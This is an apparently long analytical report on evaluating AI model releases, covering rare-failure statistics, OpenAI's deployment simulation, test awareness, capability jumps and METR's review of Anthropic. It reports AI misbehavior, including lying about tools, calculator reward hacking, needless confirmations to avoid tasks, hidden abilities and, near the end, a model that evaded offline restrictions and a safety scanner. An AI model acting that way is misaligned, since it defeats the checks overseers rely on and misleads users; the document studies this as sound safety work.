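The pauses of 2026 show that companies can stop, but not that a company will stay stopped when a rival pulls ahead. Better evidence would be a case in which a developer published a condition in advance, failed to meet it, and held back its model until it did, while a competitor released something comparable. The developer would also have to leave the condition unchanged throughout.

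Someone with no stake in the release should judge whether the evidence is good enough and be able to block the next step if it isn't. Embedded evaluators can make that judgment. Anthropic has let METR examine its models and safety practices, although according to Freedom Bunker it redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative from the findings published in November. Access alone doesn't let an evaluator stop a release, so Amodei's proposal to give a government agency or licensed tester that power matters more than adding more tests.

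Anthropic has said that it will extend the delay to pretraining if its progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory in January. If it extends the delay while Google and OpenAI continue to release models, and METR confirms that unfinished safety work is the reason, that would be stronger evidence than any of the pauses so far. If pretraining starts on schedule, outsiders will need to see the standard Anthropic set and the evidence that it was met.

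## What a limited release can reveal about rare failures

A developer might wait two weeks before relying on a model, or give it to a few organizations first, hoping that any serious fault will appear in that time. The chance of seeing a fault depends largely on how often it occurs and how many times people use the model.

### How many uses it takes to see a failure

Suppose a model has the same small chance p of failing each time someone uses it, and one use does not affect another. The chance that n uses all go well is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

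A failure that occurs once in a million conversations has only about a 9.5% chance of appearing in a trial of 100,000, so the developer will probably see no sign of it and release the model widely. In the first billion conversations after that, the failure will occur about 1,000 times. That volume is realistic, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models process billions of queries a day, while evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands.

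In practice the developer does not know p and has to use the clean record to set an upper limit on it. The usual method is to find the failure rate at which a clean record would have a 5% chance of occurring, by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is almost exactly e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this result the rule of three. After zero failures in n uses, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

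| Conversations in the trial | Chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure | Highest failure rate compatible with a clean trial (95% confidence) | Failures in a billion conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 300 per million | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 30 per million | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 63% | 3 per million | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 95% | 1 per million | 1,000 |

A million conversations may not reveal a one-in-a-million failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) that a model with this failure rate and a million queries a day would produce one harmful output a day on average. But some days would have two or three, and about 37% of days would have none.

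The rule of three also shows what a developer gains by widening access in steps. After a clean trial of 100,000 conversations, a second stage of one million should contain no more than about 30 failures, and the developer can stop when the first ones appear. A company can tolerate 30 false refund promises, but even one irreversible failure is too many, and the clean trial could not rule that out.

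Even a large trial is too small to rule out very rare failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where running the model until it fails takes too much computing. By the rule of three, a developer would need three billion clean runs to rule out a failure rate above one in a billion. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent once the public uses a model.

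These figures also assume that somebody recognizes every failure. If people recognize only one in ten, a clean record from 100,000 conversations provides no more evidence that failures are rare than a clean record from 10,000 fully checked ones. In the complaint form case, the support team saw almost none of the harm, so a clean record would provide almost no evidence.

### When trial users differ from later ones

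The arithmetic works only if the trial resembles later use. A failure rate of one in a million could mean that every conversation carries the same tiny risk. It could also mean that one conversation in 10,000 comes from a particular kind of customer, and the model fails in one of every 100 of those conversations. A trial that includes no such customers won't reveal the failure, however long it lasts.

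Developers often choose trial users in ways that make a limited release likely to miss rare failures. The organizations that get a model first tend to have technical staff and a good relationship with the developer. Attackers can wait for the full release. People also find new uses for a more capable model, which may take months.

Rewording a request can greatly change how likely a model is to answer it harmfully. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without any attempt at trickery, and estimated how often several small downloadable models would give a harmful answer. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully. The chance rose to about one in five for a rewrite that asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread." This was the worst of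 the 25 rewrites, so most changes of wording matter less. But a trial in which everybody used the original wording would have suggested that the model was almost perfectly safe on this subject.

Failure rates can also change during a release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026), an OpenAI study, tracked several kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT week by week. For a typical kind, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. OpenAI was adjusting the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so it is unclear how much of the variation came from users. Either way, two weeks with few or no failures are weaker evidence about the following year than the number of conversations would suggest.

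### Forecasting from the worst cases

A developer can learn more from the same trial by measuring how close the model came to failing. A single answer shows only whether the model failed that time. By repeating a query thousands of times, the developer can estimate what Jones and colleagues call its elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to that query shows the unwanted behavior.

Models that appear safe often have a small but real probability of responding harmfully. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of them.

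Jones and colleagues used these probabilities to forecast failures in much larger numbers of queries. They ranked the queries in a test by elicitation probability and looked at how quickly the probability rose near the top. In a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest probability is roughly the highest one would expect among 100 queries, and the highest is roughly what one would expect among 1,000. If the values near the top follow a regular pattern, a developer can extrapolate from it to estimate the highest probability among 100,000 queries.

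The observed pattern is a power law. Near the top of the ranking, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the negative logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by about the same amount. For example, the worst of 100 queries might have an elicitation probability of one in 100 million, and the worst of 1,000 might have one in 10,000. The negative base-10 logarithm has then fallen from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of one in 100, and the worst of 100,000 will have one in ten. The original test can therefore be used to forecast a failure even though none of its queries was likely to produce one.

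To make the forecast, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). This turns the power law into a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate things like the worst flood in a century, gives reasons to expect such a line under fairly general conditions.

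They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 900 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 others. Of these forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the test sizes they tried. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while a simpler method based on the average query did so in 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they encourage a developer to release the model.

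A forecast counts as accurate if it is within a factor of ten, so a forecast of one in 1,000 passes whether the true rate is one in 100 or one in 10,000. To save computing, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is lower than the probability of a harmful answer of any kind. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and, in a smaller test with complete answers, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All three models date from 2024, and the experiments do not show whether the pattern holds for the much more capable models of late 2026.

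One experiment tested something closer to perverse behavior. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, such as telling it to be a sales assistant or a medical assistant. They gave it multiple-choice questions in which one option would increase its power, prevent people from shutting it down or copy its weights elsewhere. They used a smaller test to forecast the highest chance of a bad choice in a larger one. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the smaller test made the bad choice the more likely one. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that choosing an option in a quiz is very different from taking the action.

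Estimating all these probabilities takes many samples, because the failures are rare. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed by sampling from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model. They shift the copy's internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers, which makes such answers common, and then correct for the shift. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing and can estimate a failure rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. However, it requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders do not have for most leading models. They tested it only on single replies from small models that do not reason at length before answering.

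Both methods have a more basic limitation for untested perverse behavior, which is that a developer has to define a failure before it can measure how close the model came to one. The complaints company could use them to estimate how often its assistant will promise a refund that does not exist, but nobody there would have thought to measure how often it makes a form harder to complete.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

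OpenAI's deployment simulation tries to find failures that nobody has listed, using conversations people have already had. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
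4. Have another model grade the replies for every known kind of misbehavior. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

They tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Some were replies that OpenAI forbids, such as sexual content or help with violence. Others were closer to perverse behavior, such as inventing the result of a search or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

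The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's usual test, which reuses difficult conversations from real use. OpenAI builds that test around cases its existing models handle badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average use. Both methods could address 13 cases in which the true rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the usual test in 7 (54%). According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

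The comparison covers only 13 cases, all involving forbidden content, because the usual test does not cover other kinds of misbehavior. When Williams and colleagues included every kind, the simulation predicted 84% of the large changes correctly, but there was no other test to compare it with for lying and pretended work.

They also compared it with the simplest possible forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its overall score was no better. It did well when behavior changed a lot, and its own errors outweighed its advantage when little had changed. The results for four kinds of dishonesty show how uneven it was:

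| Misbehavior (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation to avoid doing the task | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, whereas someone who assumed no change would have missed a threefold increase in a behavior that directly misleads users. But the forecast for invented facts was wrong about the direction of change, and the one for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. A developer relying on that last forecast would have thought calculator hacking had almost disappeared when it had tripled.

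In calculator hacking, which OpenAI classes as a form of reward hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. It appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misbehavior OpenAI knows of in the conversations it studied. Williams and colleagues later ran their search on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, and it would have caught the behavior in advance. This is encouraging because the new model produced calculator hacking even though the old conversations contained none. But it is only one success, tested in hindsight, and the behavior was fairly common.

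Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and ChatGPT itself. To show this, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. A faithful simulation would have produced matching rates, but for some behaviors the rates were far apart. The researchers estimate that without this mismatch, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says it has since fixed what it suspects was the main cause of the mismatch.

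OpenAI registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 both before and after the model's release. It registered the first set on March 6, 2026, before the model came out. After the release, it improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, before the team had looked at the results, which protects against adjusting the forecasts to fit them. However, a company deciding whether to release a model would have had only the March version, which did not reliably beat either of the simpler methods.

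The rule of three applies to deployment simulation as much as to a real trial. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behavior rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Detecting a new kind of misbehavior takes even more evidence. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kind. If the search needed only one example to detect a new kind, this result would rule out any that occurred in more than about one in 230,000 conversations. They assumed instead that the search needs ten examples and that there might be up to ten unknown kinds, which raises the limit to about one in 35,000.

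The sample left out business customers, API users, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so it would include almost no conversations with a company's complaints assistant.

Agents are harder to simulate than conversations because they act on files and services. Running an unreleased model on real systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast, so OpenAI has a second model simulate the response to each action. In a test with about 120,000 of its employees' coding tasks, OpenAI gave this second model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services. Another model did no better than chance at telling the real sessions from the simulated ones.

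In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was flagged for more serious misbehavior about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks. This is useful evidence about fairly common faults, but a kind of misbehavior that never appeared in those tasks could still occur once in every 18,000 tasks.

### A version for outsiders

Only developers have large numbers of recent private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the exercise in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to share their chats in exchange for free access to older OpenAI models.

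The public data worked better than its age would suggest. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with about 1.8 for forecasts based on recent private data. About 64% of the time, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more. Sheahan and Carroll found that WildChat conversations also elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to its real-world rate.

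The forecasts were much worse for the six kinds of misbehavior most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to work in the background. The errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Most WildChat conversations are short exchanges that involve no tools. An outside evaluator could use the method to check a developer's claims about an ordinary chatbot, but could not rely on it for an agent with access to a company's systems.

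### Whether models can tell they are being tested

All these estimates assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. To check whether GPT-5.2 could tell the difference, Williams and colleagues showed separate copies of the model complete records of its work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copies identified at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests. They also labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, so they could hardly distinguish the simulation from real use.

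A model that can recognize a test when asked may not otherwise think about whether it is being tested. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched the model's written reasoning for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or supervise the work. They found it in 62% to 76% of samples from alignment tests and in 0.12% of real conversations. Explicit statements that the model's alignment was being tested appeared in 1.2% to 27% of those samples and in 0.018% of real conversations. In the simulated conversations, both rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

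A model's awareness that it is being tested can change the results, and *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this has already happened in tests of alignment. In earlier work, OpenAI trained its o3 model to reason about rules against scheming, and the share of tests in which it acted covertly fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI cautioned that the model might also have become better at recognizing tests. If so, the true improvement could be smaller than these figures suggest, and running more of the same tests would not show how much smaller.

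The problem seems to be getting worse. OpenAI found that metagaming increased in o3 and newer models during training meant only to make them more capable. After testing Astra, Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, said that the model recognized tests so often that its low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment either way. Transformer, which reported Apollo's conclusion, added that Astra's written reasoning had become much harder to monitor. OpenAI wrote in its documentation that if the model tried to hide its abilities, "we would likely be unable to catch it."

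Deployment simulation addresses only part of this problem. It removes most of the clues that a model could use to recognize a test, at least for GPT-5.2, but its graders rely on the model's reasoning to detect several kinds of dishonesty. For example, they count an invented fact as dishonest when the reasoning indicates that the model knew it was untrue. If a later model reasons less openly, the measured rate of dishonesty could fall even if the model is no more honest.

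Testing a model on realistic conversations also doesn't help detect a treacherous turn, because a model waiting for a chance to misbehave has no reason to do so in an old conversation about a spreadsheet.

### Whether simulation can replace gradual release

Deployment simulation can reveal some of the same failures as a limited release before anyone outside the company is exposed to the model. A mistake in simulation does less harm than one with real customers, and simulation can cover more conversations than a few days of release to selected organizations. A developer that finds a threefold increase in lying about tools can fix it before release.

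Replaying conversations still depends on earlier releases, since somebody has to have used a previous model. The conversations also go out of date. WildChat differs from current use in several ways besides its age, but its poor results for agents suggest that forecasts from old data get worse as people's use of AI changes. Developers also need real use after the release to check the forecast, which is how OpenAI discovered its error about calculator hacking. Employees' sessions can be replayed as well as customers', so a company could simulate an internal deployment without a public release. The forecast would then describe how the model behaves with the company's own engineers.

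The method is weakest when a new model has abilities that no earlier model had. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence of robustness to sudden changes in a model's abilities. They suggest that sampling risky conversations more often, and correcting for the resulting bias, would help with rare failures. They accept that even this would not be enough if nothing in the old conversations prompts the model to use its new abilities.

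The complaints company could replay a year of old tickets to learn how a new assistant writes replies, but none of those tickets would involve editing the form. The company could add a simulated form to the replay, but it would have to rely on another model to predict how customers would react. The harm would come from customers who give up over the following weeks, and OpenAI's method normally examines only the next reply.

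A limited release of the new permission, with someone checking on the customers who gave up, would be a better test of the form. A developer can't rely much on either a small real trial or a replay of the past to test a power whose misuse nobody could reverse. For other powers, simulation is more useful the more closely each new model and its permissions resemble the previous ones.

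## How large the steps between models are

Whether a new model resembles the last one depends on what people measure. The research organization Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150. Since 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year. Judged by this index alone, AI power appears to grow in small, fairly regular steps, as gradual deployment requires.

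Some individual abilities have improved much more abruptly. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of game-like puzzles in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them, but the best AI model at the time scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the same standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. At its usual rate, the Epoch index would have risen about seven points over those six months.

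Astra also scored 99.9% on the day of its September result, with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context. Nobody had retrained the model between the two scores. A company can therefore take a large step without announcing a new model, by changing the software around an existing one.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar jump in a simulated 32-step network attack. Earlier models never finished it, but Claude Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But for a network's owner, the change from never to sometimes matters more than the exact rate, because an attacker can keep trying.

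### How a smooth average can hide a sudden change

A long task magnifies small improvements. If a model has the same chance q of succeeding at each of a task's 32 steps, and one failure ends the attempt, its chance of finishing is q^32.

| Success rate at each step | Chance of finishing the attack | Chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 3.4% | 29% |
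| 96% | 27% | 96% |
| 99% | 72% | Almost 100% |

If the model's success rate at each step rises from 80% to 90%, it is still a very poor attacker and would probably fail in all of ten attempts. A smaller rise, from 90% to 96%, lets it complete the attack more than a quarter of the time. These figures only illustrate the effect, because in a real attack some steps are harder than others and an agent can often retry.

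Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) builds a mathematics index on a scale comparable with that of the main combined index. It gives each model an ability θ, and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which describes how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The chance of a correct answer is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1.

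A model whose ability is two units below a question's difficulty answers correctly about 12% of the time if the question's discrimination is 1, and about 0.25% of the time if it is 3. In a short test, the lower rate looks like complete inability. Two more units of ability bring both figures to 50%. An average over hundreds of questions still rises smoothly, because the questions differ in difficulty and only a few are on the steep part of their curves at once.

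A permission can therefore seem safe because the model is bad at using it. The complaints company might have let an early assistant edit the form when the assistant could not produce a working one. Months without harm would look like a good record, but a slightly better model could use the same permission to discourage complaints.

Combined measures also have breaks. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later results. For three of the measures, the best fit was one straight line for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, and another for all other models. These lines show a one-off jump with the arrival of reasoning models, which then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several smoother curves did nearly as well, so the data do not firmly establish a jump. The fourth measure,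 from a test that gives models five attempts at writing working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

Epoch AI also warns that the three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers can easily train for better ones. Models may have improved more slowly at work that is harder to check. But the break coincided with changes in how developers trained and ran their models, which probably caused it. This is a problem for OpenAI's argument from continuity, because OpenAI itself treats lessons from models trained differently as less than definitive.

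### The debate over emergent abilities

Researchers were debating sudden abilities well before these results. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued in reply that the scoring method often produces the jump. If a test gives credit only for a completely correct sum, a model that gets more and more digits right will show little gain until it gets nearly all of them right. With partial credit, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

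Later work supported parts of both positions. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until a model's error in predicting its training text fell below a threshold, even with smooth scoring. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task and could sometimes predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing would be able to do it.

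The work of Schaeffer and colleagues suggests that developers should record partial success. A tester may foresee a model's first complete network attack by counting the steps it completes, but not by counting only finished attacks. The first full success is still just as important, because many real harms depend on finishing. The developer also has to know which ability to track, which is the same problem as with the complaint form.

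### How much time each step leaves

Small steps help only if people have time to observe each one. The newsletter Understanding AI lists METR's estimates of the time horizons of successive models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time.

| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
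| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

These models came out 21, eight and six months apart. The last two steps multiplied the time horizon by about the same factor, but the step from o1 to GPT-5 added a little over two hours and the step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 added nine, so the person reviewing a finished task had far more to check. GPT-5.2, the previous leader, had come out only two months before Opus 4.6 and had half the time horizon.

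Releases have also come closer together at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4 followed Claude 3.7 Sonnet by about three months in 2025. In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later and Claude Fable 5.2 seven weeks after that. These models belong to different product lines, and not all of them were large advances. OpenAI's pace has changed less. It released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 within about four months of GPT-5 in 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra within three months in 2026.

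Three weeks is enough to catch a fault that shows up every day. But research into social effects often takes longer, as Solaiman noted, so researchers may still be studying one model when its customers have moved on to the next. Even Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days could be too short for this research.

Frequent releases make each step smaller, and when a step is small enough, releasing the model in stages adds little. People who might misuse the new model already have one almost as capable, and customers have already encountered most of its faults. A company with excellent tests and reliable monitoring would need a limited release even less.

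But that reasoning fails near a threshold, where a slight improvement turns an attack that never works into one that sometimes does. It also fails if the company's tests are poor, because the limited release then has to catch what they missed. In either case, the company could release the model widely for ordinary conversation but at first limit riskier uses, such as customization by further training or software that lets the model act for long periods, to trusted customers.

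### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on how fast the steps are growing. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

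The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as reporting that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, with a lot of uncertainty, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

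The size of a step is the pace of progress multiplied by the time between releases. Suppose a company's models improve by 15 index points a year and it releases one every four months, so each model is five points better than the last. If the pace doubles, the company can keep releasing every four months and take ten-point steps, or keep the steps at five points and have only two months to observe each model. It can keep both the smaller steps and the longer observation time only by slowing progress.

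Outsiders may not notice that the pace has changed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could reasonably conclude that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. He thinks data from unreleased models rule this out. The earlier forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* treated Mythos as a large jump and noted that Anthropic credited human research for the gains but would not share the details.

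*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three recent unreleased models in July, in August or September, and in September or October. So Anthropic completed at least one more model, and perhaps two, during METR's 11-week investigation. An outside study of that length would finish too late to inform a decision about each model.

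Unreleased models can also make the steps larger for a company's customers than for its employees. If a company uses two models only internally and releases the third, its employees see three small steps while its customers see one large one. Delaying a release widens this gap if development continues in the meantime. Employees may find many faults as they use the models, but customers will still bring their own tasks to a model much stronger than the one they know.

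Epoch's public index has not shown a similar doubling in 2026. Benjamin Todd compared the two indexes earlier in the year in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* but could not get a clear explanation of why they differed. His best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch's. If he is right, Anthropic's index is more relevant to perverse behavior, because models use coding and agentic abilities to change files and run commands.

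Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR cautioned that the speed-up it estimated may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and may not extend to messier work. Infobae adds that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the speed-up look larger than it is. Outsiders also have to take much of METR's judgment on trust because of Anthropic's redactions.

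If AI is the main cause, the pace may keep rising. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted version, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She treats a model's capability as the product of training computing and the efficiency of the methods that use it. Since growth in computing did not speed up, doubling the overall pace would require efficiency to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need computing for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, labor has to increase by roughly the square of the speedup in efficiency gains. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI, she estimates that it took four to nine times as much labor at first, and perhaps ten times now, because the easier discoveries come first.

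Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure of about 12 times in informal polls, but METR considered those answers very weak evidence. Cotra's estimate also depends on a simple economic model. Still, if each model speeds up work on the next, the steps between models will keep growing for developers who keep a fixed release schedule. METR found no major bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but was not confident it had understood the possible bottlenecks correctly.

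These results complicate the idea of stopping at a threshold. Anthropic's policy defines "dramatic" acceleration as progress, plausibly caused by AI, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. The company said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra concluded from METR's report that it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but said the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. In November, people with access to private data were still unsure whether a warning should have gone off in July.

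### Systems that learn during use

All of this assumes that models come in separate versions. Developers normally train a model, freeze its parameters, test it and then release it, so customers get the same model that the testers examined. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what happens if a model keeps updating its parameters as people use it. Remembering a user's name or looking up a document doesn't count, since neither changes the parameters.

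One example is a coding assistant that learns whenever programmers accept or reject its suggestions. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting such flaws. Users who object to a refusal often turn out to have a good reason, so it gradually refuses less. This learning keeps changing the parameters that hold its safety training, with no guarantee that the training will survive.

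Such a system would meet the requirement of small steps almost perfectly, because each update could be tiny. Suppose it starts by refusing 99% of dangerous requests, and that rate falls by a tenth of a percentage point a day. A daily test with 1,000 requests would find about 990 refusals on the first day and 989 on the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After 90 days the system would refuse only 90%. Testers could miss the whole decline if they compared each day only with the one before, but it would be obvious if they compared the current version with the original.

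One remedy in the Oxford article follows this logic by limiting how far a system may drift from the state that testers examined and requiring a new evaluation if it goes further. The article also suggests keeping the parts that encode safety behavior separate from the parts that learn. According to the article, none of these ideas has been fully developed, and as of January 2026 the most advanced models did not yet learn this way at scale. A developer that had kept the original version could still roll back to it, but would lose anything useful the system had learned since.

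### How to test whether behavior carries over

Measures of ability can't show whether one model's behavior predicts the next one's. The most direct evidence so far is OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4, released about three months apart. Predicting no change in behavior worked about as well overall as OpenAI's simulation, although it missed two threefold increases. This suggests that behavior mostly carries over between neighboring models, with occasional large exceptions. The comparison covers only chat and provides little evidence about models with wider gaps in ability.

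A better test would run a long series of models on the same realistic tasks, with the same tools and permissions. Before testing each model, researchers would forecast its rate of each kind of misbehavior using only the earlier models. They could then compare the forecast errors with the gap in ability, measured both by a combined index and by the particular skills the permissions call for. Developers could begin with models they already have and use saved checkpoints to fill in the gaps between them. The series should include changes of training method, such as the arrival of reasoning models, because forecasts are most likely to fail there.

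The tasks would also have to look real. According to a November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor used AI agents to explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. The models often noticed that the setting looked fake or that the task was bait.

If the forecasts got worse gradually as the gap in ability widened, a developer could choose a step small enough to keep the error tolerable. That would strongly support Barak's expectation that lessons carry over, at least for failures common enough to measure. But if most forecasts were accurate, a few were wrong by a factor of 100, and the gap did not predict which ones, no step size would give much protection against those few. An outside evaluator with the access METR had could start with Anthropic's three unreleased models, provided the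 company agreed in advance to let the evaluator publish the errors.

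## Failures in testing and internal use before release

An AI model can affect the outside world before its developer releases it. In 2026, models from several companies broke into other organizations' computers during tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, as writing that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm." If he is right, developers need to start taking small steps before release.

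### A model built for long tasks

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) described trouble with an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods. Two months earlier, the company had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI had given some employees access to the model and monitored their use.

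Earlier models usually gave up and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In an internal evaluation, it found a better way to train a small language model, a task with a public competition. OpenAI had told it to report its results only on the company's Slack, but it followed the competition's instructions to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour getting past the restrictions meant to keep it offline, then posted its result.

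In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When an automated scanner blocked the attempt, the model broke the forbidden step into pieces that the scanner did not recognize. It wrote, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

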